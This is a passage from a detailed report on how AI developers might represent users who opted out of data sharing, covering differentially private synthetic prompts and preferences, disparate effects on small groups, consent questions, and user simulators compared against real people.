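The reports come from people who agreed to share analytics. As with deployment logs, collecting more reports does not correct for the people who refused. If 40% of owners refuse, and 2% of those who refuse use a phrase that 1% of participants use, the estimate is 0.4 percentage points too low, more than four times the standard error in the million-device example. Apple has not published the share of owners who agree.

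More people may take part because Apple asks for so little. Someone who would never give Apple her emails might agree to send a noisy report about them, but she may not know that she has agreed. Apple's *Device Analytics & Privacy* (2025) lists hardware details, performance statistics and data about how people use their devices and apps, and does not mention comparing emails with synthetic messages. Apple explains in a separate notice, *Apple Intelligence & Privacy*, that the trends it collects may concern content that its AI features process. If most people agree without thinking of their email, the sample is probably more representative and their consent less meaningful.

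Apple has added few details since 2025. In its January 2026 summary of training datasets, Apple still said that it collected trends from people who share analytics and did not train on user interactions. Its recap of the Apple Workshop on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning & AI 2026 contains no update on the email method. The papers it lists include *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, on the unequal effects of differential privacy on synthetic data.

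Apple made a larger change in September 2026, when it began asking for real conversations too. Miller (2026) reported in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that people who set up Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant, in iOS 27 can choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now". Apple already collected this kind of data from people who opted in, but it now also uses it to train its foundation models. According to iphone-ticker.de's *KI-Training jetzt doch mit persönlichen Nutzerdaten*, the data includes the conversation history in the new Siri app. Unlike the email totals, that history can show people correcting the assistant or asking again.

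The new setting does not cover everything that people process with Writing Tools or Photos, according to Faq-mac's *Cómo asegurarte de que Apple no utiliza tus datos de Siri AI* (2026). People who want to stay out of the aggregated trends must turn off analytics separately. Apple could now test its synthetic method on people who share both kinds of data. It could use noisy reports from their devices to build synthetic Siri requests, then compare these with what they really asked. Apple has not announced such a test.

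## Synthetic prompts and preferences made from private conversations

Apple polls phones because it does not collect the emails it wants to imitate. A chatbot developer often already stores the conversations it may not train its chatbot on. It could train another model on them under differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the result, and then use only what that model writes. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) introduced a two-step version of this for users' requests. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) did something similar for preferences.

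### Synthetic requests in two steps

Yu and colleagues, working at Google Research, wanted to protect users from contractors who read their requests to answer or rank them, and from chatbots that memorise requests and repeat them to strangers. They were not trying to replace the conversations of people who had opted out.

To see how much users reveal, researchers used GPT-3.5 to search 12,472 requests from a public set of Chatbot Arena conversations, whose publishers had already tried to remove personal information. It flagged possibly sensitive details in more than 20% of the requests, but many of the flags were false alarms. In samples the researchers checked by hand, the share of correct flags ranged from 21% for people's names to 41% for job titles.

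The main experiment used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations from 2023, as a stand-in for private data. The researchers kept only the first message of each English conversation, and removed duplicates, conversations with redacted names and anything a moderation filter had flagged. This left about 200,000 requests, of which 180,000 became the training set.

In the first step, they fine-tuned LLaMA 13B, a language model from Meta, on these real requests. In ordinary training, each example adjusts the model to predict that example better. Private training scales down any adjustment above a fixed size, which is called clipping, and adds random noise to the combined adjustment from each batch. The resulting generator then wrote a million synthetic requests. It could have written more without further loss of privacy, because the privacy limit applies to the generator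 and so to everything it produces.

The synthetic requests had a slightly different mix of subjects from the real ones, and the second step corrected this. The researchers sorted the synthetic requests into 1,000 clusters by meaning and counted each real request as a vote for the nearest cluster. They added noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each cluster's total, then drew synthetic requests from each cluster in proportion to its noisy total. An average cluster had 180 votes, so the noise typically changed its share by about 6%. The cluster with the most votes contained questions about programming in Python, and the one with the fewest contained gibberish.

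Counting votes weakens the privacy guarantee only slightly. It raised the privacy parameter ε from 5.94 to 5.98 in one version and from 2.86 to 2.91 in a stricter one.

### How the synthetic requests compared with real ones

Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer every request, real or synthetic, and fine-tuned 7B LLaMA models on the results. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 800 real requests with those of a baseline model. The baseline had been trained on requests from FLAN, a collection of public language tasks that OpenAI also tried for InstructGPT.

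| Requests used for training | ε | Win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Real | No privacy limit | 68.9% |
| Real, with private training | 5.94 | 60.7% |
| Synthetic, first step only | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Synthetic, both steps | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic, both steps | 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic, both steps, 300,000 requests | 5.98 | 68.1% |

The synthetic requests came within about a point of the real ones. They did much better than private training on the real requests, probably because that method also has to add noise while the model learns the answers, which are usually much longer than the requests. The gap was larger on AlpacaEval, a set of public test questions, with 74.2% for real requests and 71.6% for synthetic ones.

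The second step also raised the MAUVE score, which approaches 1 as two collections of text become more alike. With ε near 6, the score rose from 0.912 to 0.975. This may overstate the improvement, because that version of MAUVE compares texts using the same kind of embeddings the researchers had used to select the requests. On a version based on word frequencies, the score rose only from 0.942 to 0.961.

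This is good evidence that the method can recover what people commonly ask. It is weaker evidence that the method can recover rare requests, because 800 random requests contain few of them and the researchers had already removed other languages and flagged material. The method also recovers none of the users' behaviour after the first message. For example, it might produce a synthetic counterpart to a hospital administrator's request to find uncovered shifts, but not to her later correction about the two nurses.

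Synthetic requests also don't recover users' preferences. They worked about as well as real requests for reinforcement learning, but the reward model had learned from public preference data.

### Synthetic preferences

Gao and Yang start from private preference labels. Their algorithm, DPPrefSyn, uses public prompts and spends the whole privacy budget on learning what people prefer:

1. An embedding model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Subtracting the rejected answer's numbers from the preferred answer's gives a direction that represents the choice.
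2. A private form of principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, reduces each list from 1,024 numbers to 20.
3. A private clustering method sorts the choices into five groups, so that people who like short answers and people who like detail can end up in different groups.
4. Each group gets its own simple reward model, which learns from that group's choices with clipping and noise.
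5. For each public prompt, a language model writes five answers. The algorithm picks one of the reward models at random, with larger groups more likely to come up, and keeps the answers with the highest and lowest scores as the new preference pair. It drops the pair if the scores are too close.

The reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts the chance of a choice as σ(θ · z), where z is the shortened list for that choice and θ is the group's list of weights. A positive weight means the group tends to like whatever the corresponding number represents.

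Gao and Yang tested this on three datasets: OpenAssistant (14,167 comparisons of chatbot answers), Anthropic-HH (160,800 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness) and TL;DR (92,858 comparisons of summaries). They first trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, to imitate the preferred answers. They then trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preferences without a separate reward model. The win rates below show how often GPT-4o chose the finished model's answer over the one that people had preferred in the test data.

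| Dataset | Training data | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Real | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 8.2% |
| OpenAssistant | Synthetic | 9.9% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 11.9% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Anthropic-HH | Real | 35.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 36.7% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Anthropic-HH | Synthetic | 55.1% | 56.0% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
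| TL;DR | Real | 59.7% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 63.0% | 63.1% | 64.5% |
| TL;DR | Synthetic | 67.5% | 68.1% | 68.5% | 68.6% | 71.0% | 72.2% |

### Why the synthetic data beat the real data

In the paper's main comparison, on Anthropic-HH at ε = 2, synthetic data reached 56.48% and real data 37.02%. It would be surprising if noisy copies of people's preferences were better than the originals, and most of the gap comes from how the researchers trained the baseline.

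The 37.02% figure comes from training Pythia directly on the real comparisons with clipping and noise. Training used half the data for imitation and the other half for DPO, so each stage had about 80,000 comparisons. The noise made little difference here, since the real data reached only 38.72% without it.

The larger difference is in the answers that Pythia imitated. The preferred answers in the synthetic data came from LLaMA-7B-chat, a finished chatbot, while those in the real data came from earlier models that Anthropic was still developing. After imitation alone, the win rate was 55.21% with the synthetic data and 31.53% with the real data. DPO then added 1.3 points for the synthetic data and 5.5 for the real data. Most of the synthetic data's advantage therefore comes from imitating a better chatbot, which requires no private data.

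Gao and Yang ran two checks on this, both on OpenAssistant at ε = 4. When the baseline used answers from LLaMA-7B-chat, its win rate rose from 6.12% to 9.52%, compared with 11.85% for DPPrefSyn. When DPPrefSyn used the OpenAssistant prompts instead of a larger public set, its win rate fell to 10.39%. They conclude that neither the prompts nor the answers fully explain DPPrefSyn's advantage. But the two adjusted rates differ by only 0.9 points, and with 712 test prompts the standard error of each is about 1.1 points.

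Whether synthetic data beats real data can depend on which chatbot writes the answers. Qwen-3-4B, a newer model, won 54.9% of comparisons after training on the real data. After training on the synthetic data, it won 86.5% when another Qwen model had written the answers but 51.7% when Llama-3-8B had.

A more informative test would keep the public prompts and generated answers but choose between the answers without private preferences. Gao and Yang did not report such a test. They came closest to directly measuring what the method learns about people when they tested its simple reward model, which predicted 66% of the choices in held-out Anthropic-HH data. That is clearly better than guessing, but much more modest than the win rates suggest.

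### Why small groups lose most

Limiting one person's influence on a result also limits the influence of a small group. In the simplest form of differential privacy, adding k people's data can make a result at most e^(kε) times as likely. If ε is 0.1, five people can make it at most about 1.6 times as likely. A developer could hardly tell from the result whether the five had taken part, let alone what they wanted. This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so it applies to every algorithm that meets the definition.

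With ε near 6, differential privacy allows each example more influence, but clipping and noise still favour large groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clipping limits each example's influence to 1 and the noise has a typical size of 10. A thousand examples that push the model in the same direction can add up to 1,000, a hundred times the noise, while ten such examples can add up to only 10, which the noise can easily cancel.

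Clipping can also shrink a small group's gradients more than other groups', because the model predicts unfamiliar examples badly, which makes their gradients larger. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) measured this on images of handwritten digits, with the 8s cut to 500 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With differential privacy at ε = 6.2, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s. With only clipping or only noise, it still recognised 93% of the 8s, so most of the lost accuracy came from combining the two.

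They found the same pattern in text. A private model that classified tweets as positive or negative lost more accuracy on African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 examples, than on standard English. The private version of a model trained to predict the next word in Reddit posts favoured very common words. It performed worse for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, although it did better for people who used very few words. Yu and colleagues noticed a related effect in their generator. Long requests influence training more than short ones, so tight clipping, which limits that influence, made the generator write shorter requests.

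How much accuracy a group loses under private training depends on more than its size. In another of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's tests, private training did little harm to accuracy on reptiles, a fairly small class. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that the minority group did not always lose more accuracy on two census-type datasets, and suggests that the complexity of a group's data also matters.

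A synthetic dataset can also contain the right number of examples from a group and still represent it badly. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, tested three private generators, mostly on tables such as census and hospital records. One made small groups larger than they were in the real data, and another made them smaller. In both cases, models that learned from the synthetic data tended to lose more accuracy on the small groups. The second step of Yu's method has the same weakness. It can give a rare kind of request roughly its true share, but the requests still come from a generator that may have learned little about that kind.

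Newer work on medical text had similar results. Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*, generated synthetic hospital notes, trained a model on them to recognise the ten most frequent diagnoses in the data, and tested it on real notes. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed diagnoses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result, was 0.70 with real notes and 0.54 with synthetic notes at ε = 8 when every diagnosis made was counted. When each of the ten diagnoses had equal weight, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.40, so performance dropped more on the less common of the ten. Synthetic notes made without a privacy limit scored 0.66 and 0.61 on the two measures, which suggests that the privacy limit caused most of the loss.

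The size of the loss depends heavily on the task. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) found a slight loss when a model was trained on private synthetic text to recognise causes of death, but a large one when the task was to recognise book genres. In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (2024), Islam, Wang and colleagues found that private training can increase bias against protected groups and that the effect varies with the data.

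DPPrefSyn also discards any cluster that contains less than a ninth of the comparisons. On Anthropic-HH, a group with its own distinct taste therefore needs almost 18,000 comparisons to get a reward model. The rule exists because very small clusters would need more noise to protect privacy. Gao and Yang showed that the clustering could separate simulated readers who wanted answers for schoolchildren from those who wanted answers for PhD students, but they ran that test without noise and on two groups with opposite tastes.

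*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a separate generator for each group can help in some settings. But the developer has to know each person's group, and a very small group may not have enough data to overcome the noise in training.

People with unusual data may get less protection as well as less accuracy. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which real records were used to generate synthetic text. Differential privacy made this much harder on average, but it protected unusual records less than random ones. About 40% of the remaining risk fell on a tenth of the records, and nothing about a record predicted whether it would be among them.

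### Whether a private copy respects an opt-out

A developer that runs these methods only on consenting users' conversations gives those users more privacy but learns nothing new about the people who refused. To represent them, it has to process their conversations too. Neither experiment tested this, since both used datasets that other researchers had already published.

The case for allowing it is that many people opt out to keep their conversations from reaching anyone else. If a woman fears that a contractor will read about her illness or that a chatbot will repeat the details, synthetic data largely answers both fears, because contractors never see her words and the generator is very unlikely to reproduce them. When Yu and colleagues planted fake phone numbers and addresses in the training data, a generator trained without differential privacy revealed those that appeared ten or more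 times, while those trained with it revealed none. Differential privacy is also defined by comparison with a dataset that leaves her out, as she asked. If ε is small enough, the developer gets almost the same result whether or not it honours her opt-out, and using her conversations may produce a chatbot that serves people like her better.

This argument depends on a small ε. At ε = 5.98, one request can make a result almost 400 times as likely. The limit also applies per request, not per person, so the formal guarantee is very weak for a user who sends dozens of messages about the same illness. A developer could set the limit per person, but that would require more noise or more users.

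The argument against this approach is that a user's refusal covers any use of their conversations, however well it protects privacy. Fine-tuning a generator on a conversation is training on it, and so is fitting a reward model to someone's choices. The settings that OpenAI and Anthropic offer concern training itself, not only leaks. Protecting privacy doesn't help people who want to opt out for other reasons, as some of the ChatGPT users in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* did.

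Differential privacy also does not help people who object as a group. Suppose translators turn off training because they don't want their corrections to help automate their work. The method hides what each translator wrote but lets the developer learn from all of them together. Adding more noise cannot fix this, because the synthetic data is useful to the developer only if the missing users, as a group, change the result.

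Regulators' statements support both sides. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, wrote that anonymising personal data is itself a use of that data and needs a legal basis. It added that this use can be compatible with the company's original purpose for collecting the data, as long as the result is reliably anonymous. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission warned AI companies in January 2024 that they may be liable if they break their privacy commitments to customers. Neither statement addresses synthetic data made from the chats of users who opted out of training, so much depends on what the developer promised. A company that said it would not train on a hospital's conversations would find it hard to argue that it could still train a synthetic-data generator on them.

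Developers could avoid much of the dispute by letting users allow private synthesis only, as a third choice between full training and none. Business customers could agree to this in their contracts, with a stated ε and a limit per person. Some people would still refuse, but the developer would at least know how many, and could check whether people who chose the middle option ask for different things from those who allow everything.

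## Simulated users: assistants trained on them and tested with people

Neither Yu's synthetic requests nor GDPval's tasks include a user's follow-up messages. Developers can generate these with a user simulator, a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation. The simulator and the assistant exchange messages, and the developer can train the assistant on thousands of these conversations without involving a person.

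The usual way to make a simulator is to tell an ordinary chatbot to play a user, which appeals to developers without conversation logs because it requires none. But chatbots tend to play users who are unusually cooperative and write in tidy sentences. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much this matters by training copies of one assistant against different simulators and then having 283 people use the trained assistants.

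### Conversations in return for free access

The most realistic of their simulators was trained on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe in *WildChat* how researchers offered free access to ChatGPT through a public website in return for anonymous transcripts. Visitors needed no account but had to consent twice, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The first version had a million conversations, and the largest release covers April 2023 to July 2025. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that WildChat's users gave no ratings, so the collection records behaviour but contains no preference labels.

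WildChat's users are close to the opposite of the missing users, since they let researchers publish their conversations. They are not typical chatbot users either. *AI Fiction in the Wild* cites research showing that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they dominate a random sample of Microsoft's chatbot logs. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that the arrangement may attract people with sensitive or forbidden requests. The ChatGPT users who donated their histories for *Bowling with ChatGPT* had longer conversations with more turns. That may be partly because donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to qualify.

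Much of WildChat is also repetitive. Suh and colleagues dropped every conversation whose first message contained a seven-word phrase that appeared more than 100 times in the collection. This removed 36% of the English conversations in the first version and 76% of the new ones in the largest release. This and other filtering left about 269,000 conversations for training.

### Four simulators and one reward

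For each simulated conversation, a language model summarised what the user wanted in a real WildChat conversation. The simulator received this summary as its goal, but the assistant had to work out the goal from the simulator's messages, as it would with a person.

All four simulators used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters:

- **Plain role-play.** The model writes every user message. Its instructions tell it to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and avoid effort.
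- **Role-play with a real opening.** The first message comes from a WildChat user, and the model writes the rest.
- **Role-play with personas.** The first message is real, and the model then plays a randomly chosen type of user, such as an impatient one or a careless typist.
- **Fine-tuned.** The first message is real, and a version of the model trained on WildChat users' messages writes the rest.

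The fine-tuned simulator learned to predict what a user would write next, given the goal and the conversation so far. It also learned when users stop, whereas the role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation.

The assistant was a much smaller Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. It talked to a simulator for up to five turns, a limit that 91% of WildChat conversations fall within. Two other language models then read the whole conversation and the user's goal, and each scored the assistant from 0 to 10 on whether it had addressed the goal and been useful and clear. The reward was the average of the two scores. The assistant held five conversations from each starting point, and training reinforced its replies in the higher-scoring ones. One training run used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

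The simulators therefore provided user behaviour but not preferences. The judges, two language models, decided which replies were good, using the same scoring instructions for every simulator. This makes the comparison between simulators fair, but it also means that the assistants learned the judges' preferences.

### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific. Each person worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and picked a topic from a list. They wrote to two unlabelled assistants at once for at least five turns, each time choosing the better reply and continuing from it.

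| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training the assistant against a plain role-play simulator made no detectable difference in tests with people, even though it raised the judges' average score from 68.5 to 88.5 on a 100-point scale when the assistant talked to that same simulator. The assistant had mostly learned to handle one artificial user. With the fine-tuned simulator, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5.

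Training with the fine-tuned simulator improved the assistant modestly. Participants often described that assistant as more personal and better at keeping track of context. It tended to lose when they wanted a short answer or a strict format, because some found its answers too long or too literary. The hospital administrator, who likes short answers and wants a printable table, might have preferred the untrained one.

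The participants did not try the assistants trained with real openings or personas. Plain role-play invents the first message as well as the reactions, so it differs from the fine-tuned simulator in two ways. The 57.3% win rate therefore doesn't separate the effect of realistic behaviour from that of realistic requests.

### Personas, model size and task

An automated test, WildBench, helps separate the two. It consists of 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant writes the final reply in each, and language models judge it against about 11 requirements written for that conversation. Suh and colleagues used three judges that had played no part in the training.

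| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 51.1% |
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with a real opening | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Training with real openings improved the assistant, and adding realistic reactions improved it further. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with role-play and real openings 60% of the time. The evidence for personas is weaker, since adding them to real openings produced a win rate of 51.0% (±2.8 points), an improvement that may be due to chance.

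Using a larger model for role-play didn't clearly help either. When a newer 32-billion-parameter model played the personas, the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one was 63.3%, not significantly better than before. With fine-tuned simulators, the win rate rose from 67.9% at 7 billion parameters to 75.0% at 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model plays a more fluent user but not a more typical one, whereas a larger model trained on real messages imitates them more accurately.

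The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended tasks. Compared with plain role-play, the fine-tuned simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 points in editing. It made no significant difference in maths or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding what the user wants. The human study covered only writing, so its 58% probably reflects the kind of task where the method helps most. Businesses that use Claude through the API mostly send coding and office tasks, so they may gain less.

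A developer that already has real logs could also train on them directly, without a simulator. Suh and colleagues tried this by training an assistant on single replies within real WildChat conversations. On WildBench, it did as well as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons between them. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies to real conversations. In full simulated conversations, the simulator-trained assistant scored higher, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. No people compared the two, so the case for building a simulator rather than training directly on the logs rests on a small difference in automated scores.

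### How far simulated behaviour is from real behaviour

A simulator can go wrong by leaving out things that people do or by adding things that they don't. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measured both errors. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, gave the goal of each to 24 simulators, and compared the resulting conversations with the real ones in three steps:

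1. **Describe.** A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they make requests, react to answers, give background and write. It leaves out the subject, so that a demanding novelist and a demanding programmer can look alike.
2. **Cluster.** An algorithm sorts the descriptions' embeddings into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
3. **Compare.** For each cluster c, the researchers calculate its share of the real conversations, P(c), and its share of the simulated ones, Q(c).

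In a test of whether the clusters made sense, 15 people saw sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. They picked the odd one out 87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It gives different results depending on which distribution comes first:

forward KL = Σ P(c) × ln(P(c) / Q(c))

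backward KL = Σ Q(c) × ln(Q(c) / P(c))

Suppose 10% of real users give up after a bad answer but only 1% of simulated users do. That cluster adds 0.10 × ln(10), or 0.23, to the forward KL and slightly lowers the backward KL. A high forward KL therefore indicates low recall, meaning the simulator misses real behaviour. If instead 10% of simulated users but only 1% of real users thank the assistant profusely, that cluster adds 0.23 to the backward KL. A high backward KL indicates low precision, meaning the simulator often produces behaviour that is rare among real users.

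Even two groups of real people differ a little. As a baseline, Mehri and colleagues matched each conversation with one in which a different WildChat user had a similar goal. These are the results for that baseline, three of the best simulators and two combinations:

| Compared with real users | Coding, forward | Coding, backward | Writing, forward | Writing, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
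| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.482 | 0.489 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.424 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.462 | 0.470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.244 | 0.269 | 0.405 | 0.415 |

The best role-playing models were about ten times as far from real users as real users were from one another for coding, and about thirty times as far for writing. UserLM-8b, a small model fine-tuned on WildChat, came closest to real users for writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations, which gave it an unfair advantage.

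Combining simulators means choosing one at random to play the user in each conversation. Pairing Gemini with GPT-5.4 closed about a tenth of the gap for coding. For writing, pairing Gemini with UserLM-8b slightly reduced the invented behaviour but missed a little more real behaviour than UserLM-8b did alone. Combinations help only when the simulators behave differently, and many of the 24 behaved similarly. A developer that gets the same result from several simulators may therefore still have little evidence about real users.

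In coding conversations, Gemini was good at asking for alternatives, rejecting proposals and pointing out errors, so it could probably write a message like the administrator's complaint about the missing nurses. It failed to reproduce terse messages and curt commands, and added friendliness, thanks and formal pleasantries. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 146 people with simulated users as they planned trips, recipes, gifts and courses of study. People more often worked step by step, while simulators more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts.

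Some of the gap that Mehri and colleagues measured between real and simulated users may come from the assistants. The real users talked to older versions of ChatGPT, while the simulators talked to a newer Qwen model, and people's messages depend on the replies they get. The baseline, which compares real users with each other, doesn't include this difference.

The measure is also insensitive to rare behaviour. If five of the 5,000 real conversations show a certain behaviour and no simulated one does, this adds only about 0.008 to the forward KL, less than a third of the baseline for coding. A simulator could leave out a small group and still score almost as well, and training later simulators on its output could make the omission worse.

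### Customers who are too easy to please

Simulators are also used to test AI agents. In τ-bench, for example, an agent changes flights or processes returns for a customer played by a language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the full test with 451 people as customers on 165 tasks, then repeated the tasks with the same agent and 31 simulators.

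The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, one of the simulators. They were polite in 15% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. In one task, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the human customer typed only those. GPT-4o replied in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number.

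After each conversation, the customer filled in a survey, so the researchers could compare judgments as well as behaviour. GPT-5.1, which they examined in detail, was far too positive about the experience. Its ratings exceeded people's by 55% of the scale for the agent's resemblance to a human and by 18% for overall performance. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A developer that used such ratings as preference labels would overestimate how much people enjoyed dealing with the agent.

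The benchmark's automatic check of the final database was also a poor substitute for people's judgment, since people considered the task a success in 71% of the conversations that failed it.

Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into a score from 0 to 100 for how closely simulators match real users. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM-8b scored 62.0, even though it had learned from real users. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and the agent it talked to succeeded less often than it did with people. The researchers think this is because small specialised models have trouble following complicated role-play instructions. HumanLM-opinion, another specialised simulator, scored 46.9, although it was almost as close to real users as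 Gemini was in Mehri's coding comparison.

So a simulator that behaves realistically in ordinary chats may fail in other kinds of conversation. This is a serious problem when simulators stand in for business users, whose conversations often involve long files, company rules and software.

In a small test, better instructions did not solve the problem. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, about twice as often as people did, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

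### A simulator learns from the people who stayed

The simulator that helped in Suh's experiment needed real conversations, but the users a developer most needs to simulate are those who refuse to share theirs. The developer could fine-tune a simulator on conversations from its own consenting users instead of on WildChat. That data would be newer and probably more typical, but the simulator would still learn how consenting users react. Fine-tuning on the missing users' conversations under differential privacy would again raise the question of whether that respects their refusal.

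The result with people offers some hope, because the simulator learned from visitors to a free website and still improved an assistant for paid participants recruited elsewhere. Most users probably share some behaviour, such as asking for a change, rephrasing a request or stopping when satisfied. If the hospital administrator reacts much as a WildChat user with the same goal would, the simulator can stand in for her even though she is missing from its training data.

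The assumption is weaker for people whose reason for leaving affects how they write. Someone who distrusts the company may leave out names, dates and background, and refuse to give them when the assistant asks. A simulator based on people who share freely would rarely do this, so the assistant would learn to rely on asking for more details instead of giving the best answer it could without them.

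A developer could take the missing users' goals from another source, such as the tasks professionals wrote for GDPval, and have a fine-tuned simulator write the follow-up messages. The requests would then resemble those of business users, but the reactions would still be those of WildChat users. The simulator might also struggle with tasks that come with a folder of files, since it was trained only on short goals and conversations. Telling a model to act like a hospital administrator does not fill the gap either, because the result depends on what the model already associates with such people, as it does when models give the opinions of a demographic group.

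All three studies measured how closely simulated users resembled the people who took part. Mehri and colleagues used only English conversations from WildChat, whose users they believe skew towards software developers. The other two studies recruited people through Prolific. Suh's participants wrote about topics from a list and were told not to enter sensitive personal information. Zhou's were all in the United States and pretended to be customers, so they had no real flight at stake. These choices protect privacy and make the experiments easier to control, but they leave out much of what distinguishes a business user with a confidential file or a person who has opted out of training.

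### Testing with the missing users

A developer would first need to know whether missing users behave differently from the users whose logs it has. Mehri's method could measure this without the conversations leaving the customer's systems. A hospital, for example, could run the description and clustering software itself, using clusters the developer had already defined, and return only the share of conversations in each. The developer would compare these shares with those of consenting users who had similar goals. If the divergence were close to the baseline between real users, a simulator trained on consenting users would be a reasonable substitute. If it were large, imitating consenting users better would not solve the problem. The hospital would still have to agree to the analysis, and would need thousands of conversations to fill 500 clusters reliably.

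A separate test is needed to find out whether the trained assistant serves the missing users better, and those users have to take part in it. Hospital staff could do their normal work with two unlabelled assistants inside the hospital's own systems and choose the better reply at each turn. The hospital would send the developer the votes and keep the text of the conversations. One assistant should be trained with the simulator and the other directly on the consenting users' logs, since the developer already has that alternative.

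Consumers who have opted out are harder to reach through an employer, but a chatbot could invite a random sample of them to vote on replies without storing their messages. Researchers could also ask them to donate old conversations. The donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* used the right of access in EU data protection law to get theirs, and people who opt out of training keep that right.

The study would have to be fairly large. Suh's estimate of 58.1% has a margin of error of 3.8 points. Comparing missing users with consenting users in two groups the size of Suh's sample would give a margin of about 5 points on the difference, so the study could easily fail to detect a gain that was two or three points smaller for the missing users.

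People declining to take part would add more uncertainty than the limited sample size. If half of the people invited took part and preferred the new assistant 58% of the time, the figure for everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 29% to 79%. The developer could narrow that range only by assuming something about the people who declined or by persuading more of them to take part.

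## Language models answering for absent groups

A developer with no preference labels from hospital administrators can describe an administrator to a language model and ask which of two answers that person would prefer. Survey researchers tried this kind of role-play early and could check the results against real people's answers. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested a 2023 model this way in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024).

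### ChatGPT as 7,530 survey respondents

The human answers came from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Study, in which people rate from 0 to 100 how warmly they feel towards groups such as Muslims, Christians or the Republican Party. For each of 7,530 respondents, the researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo a persona with the same age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. ChatGPT then rated the same groups about 30 times per persona.

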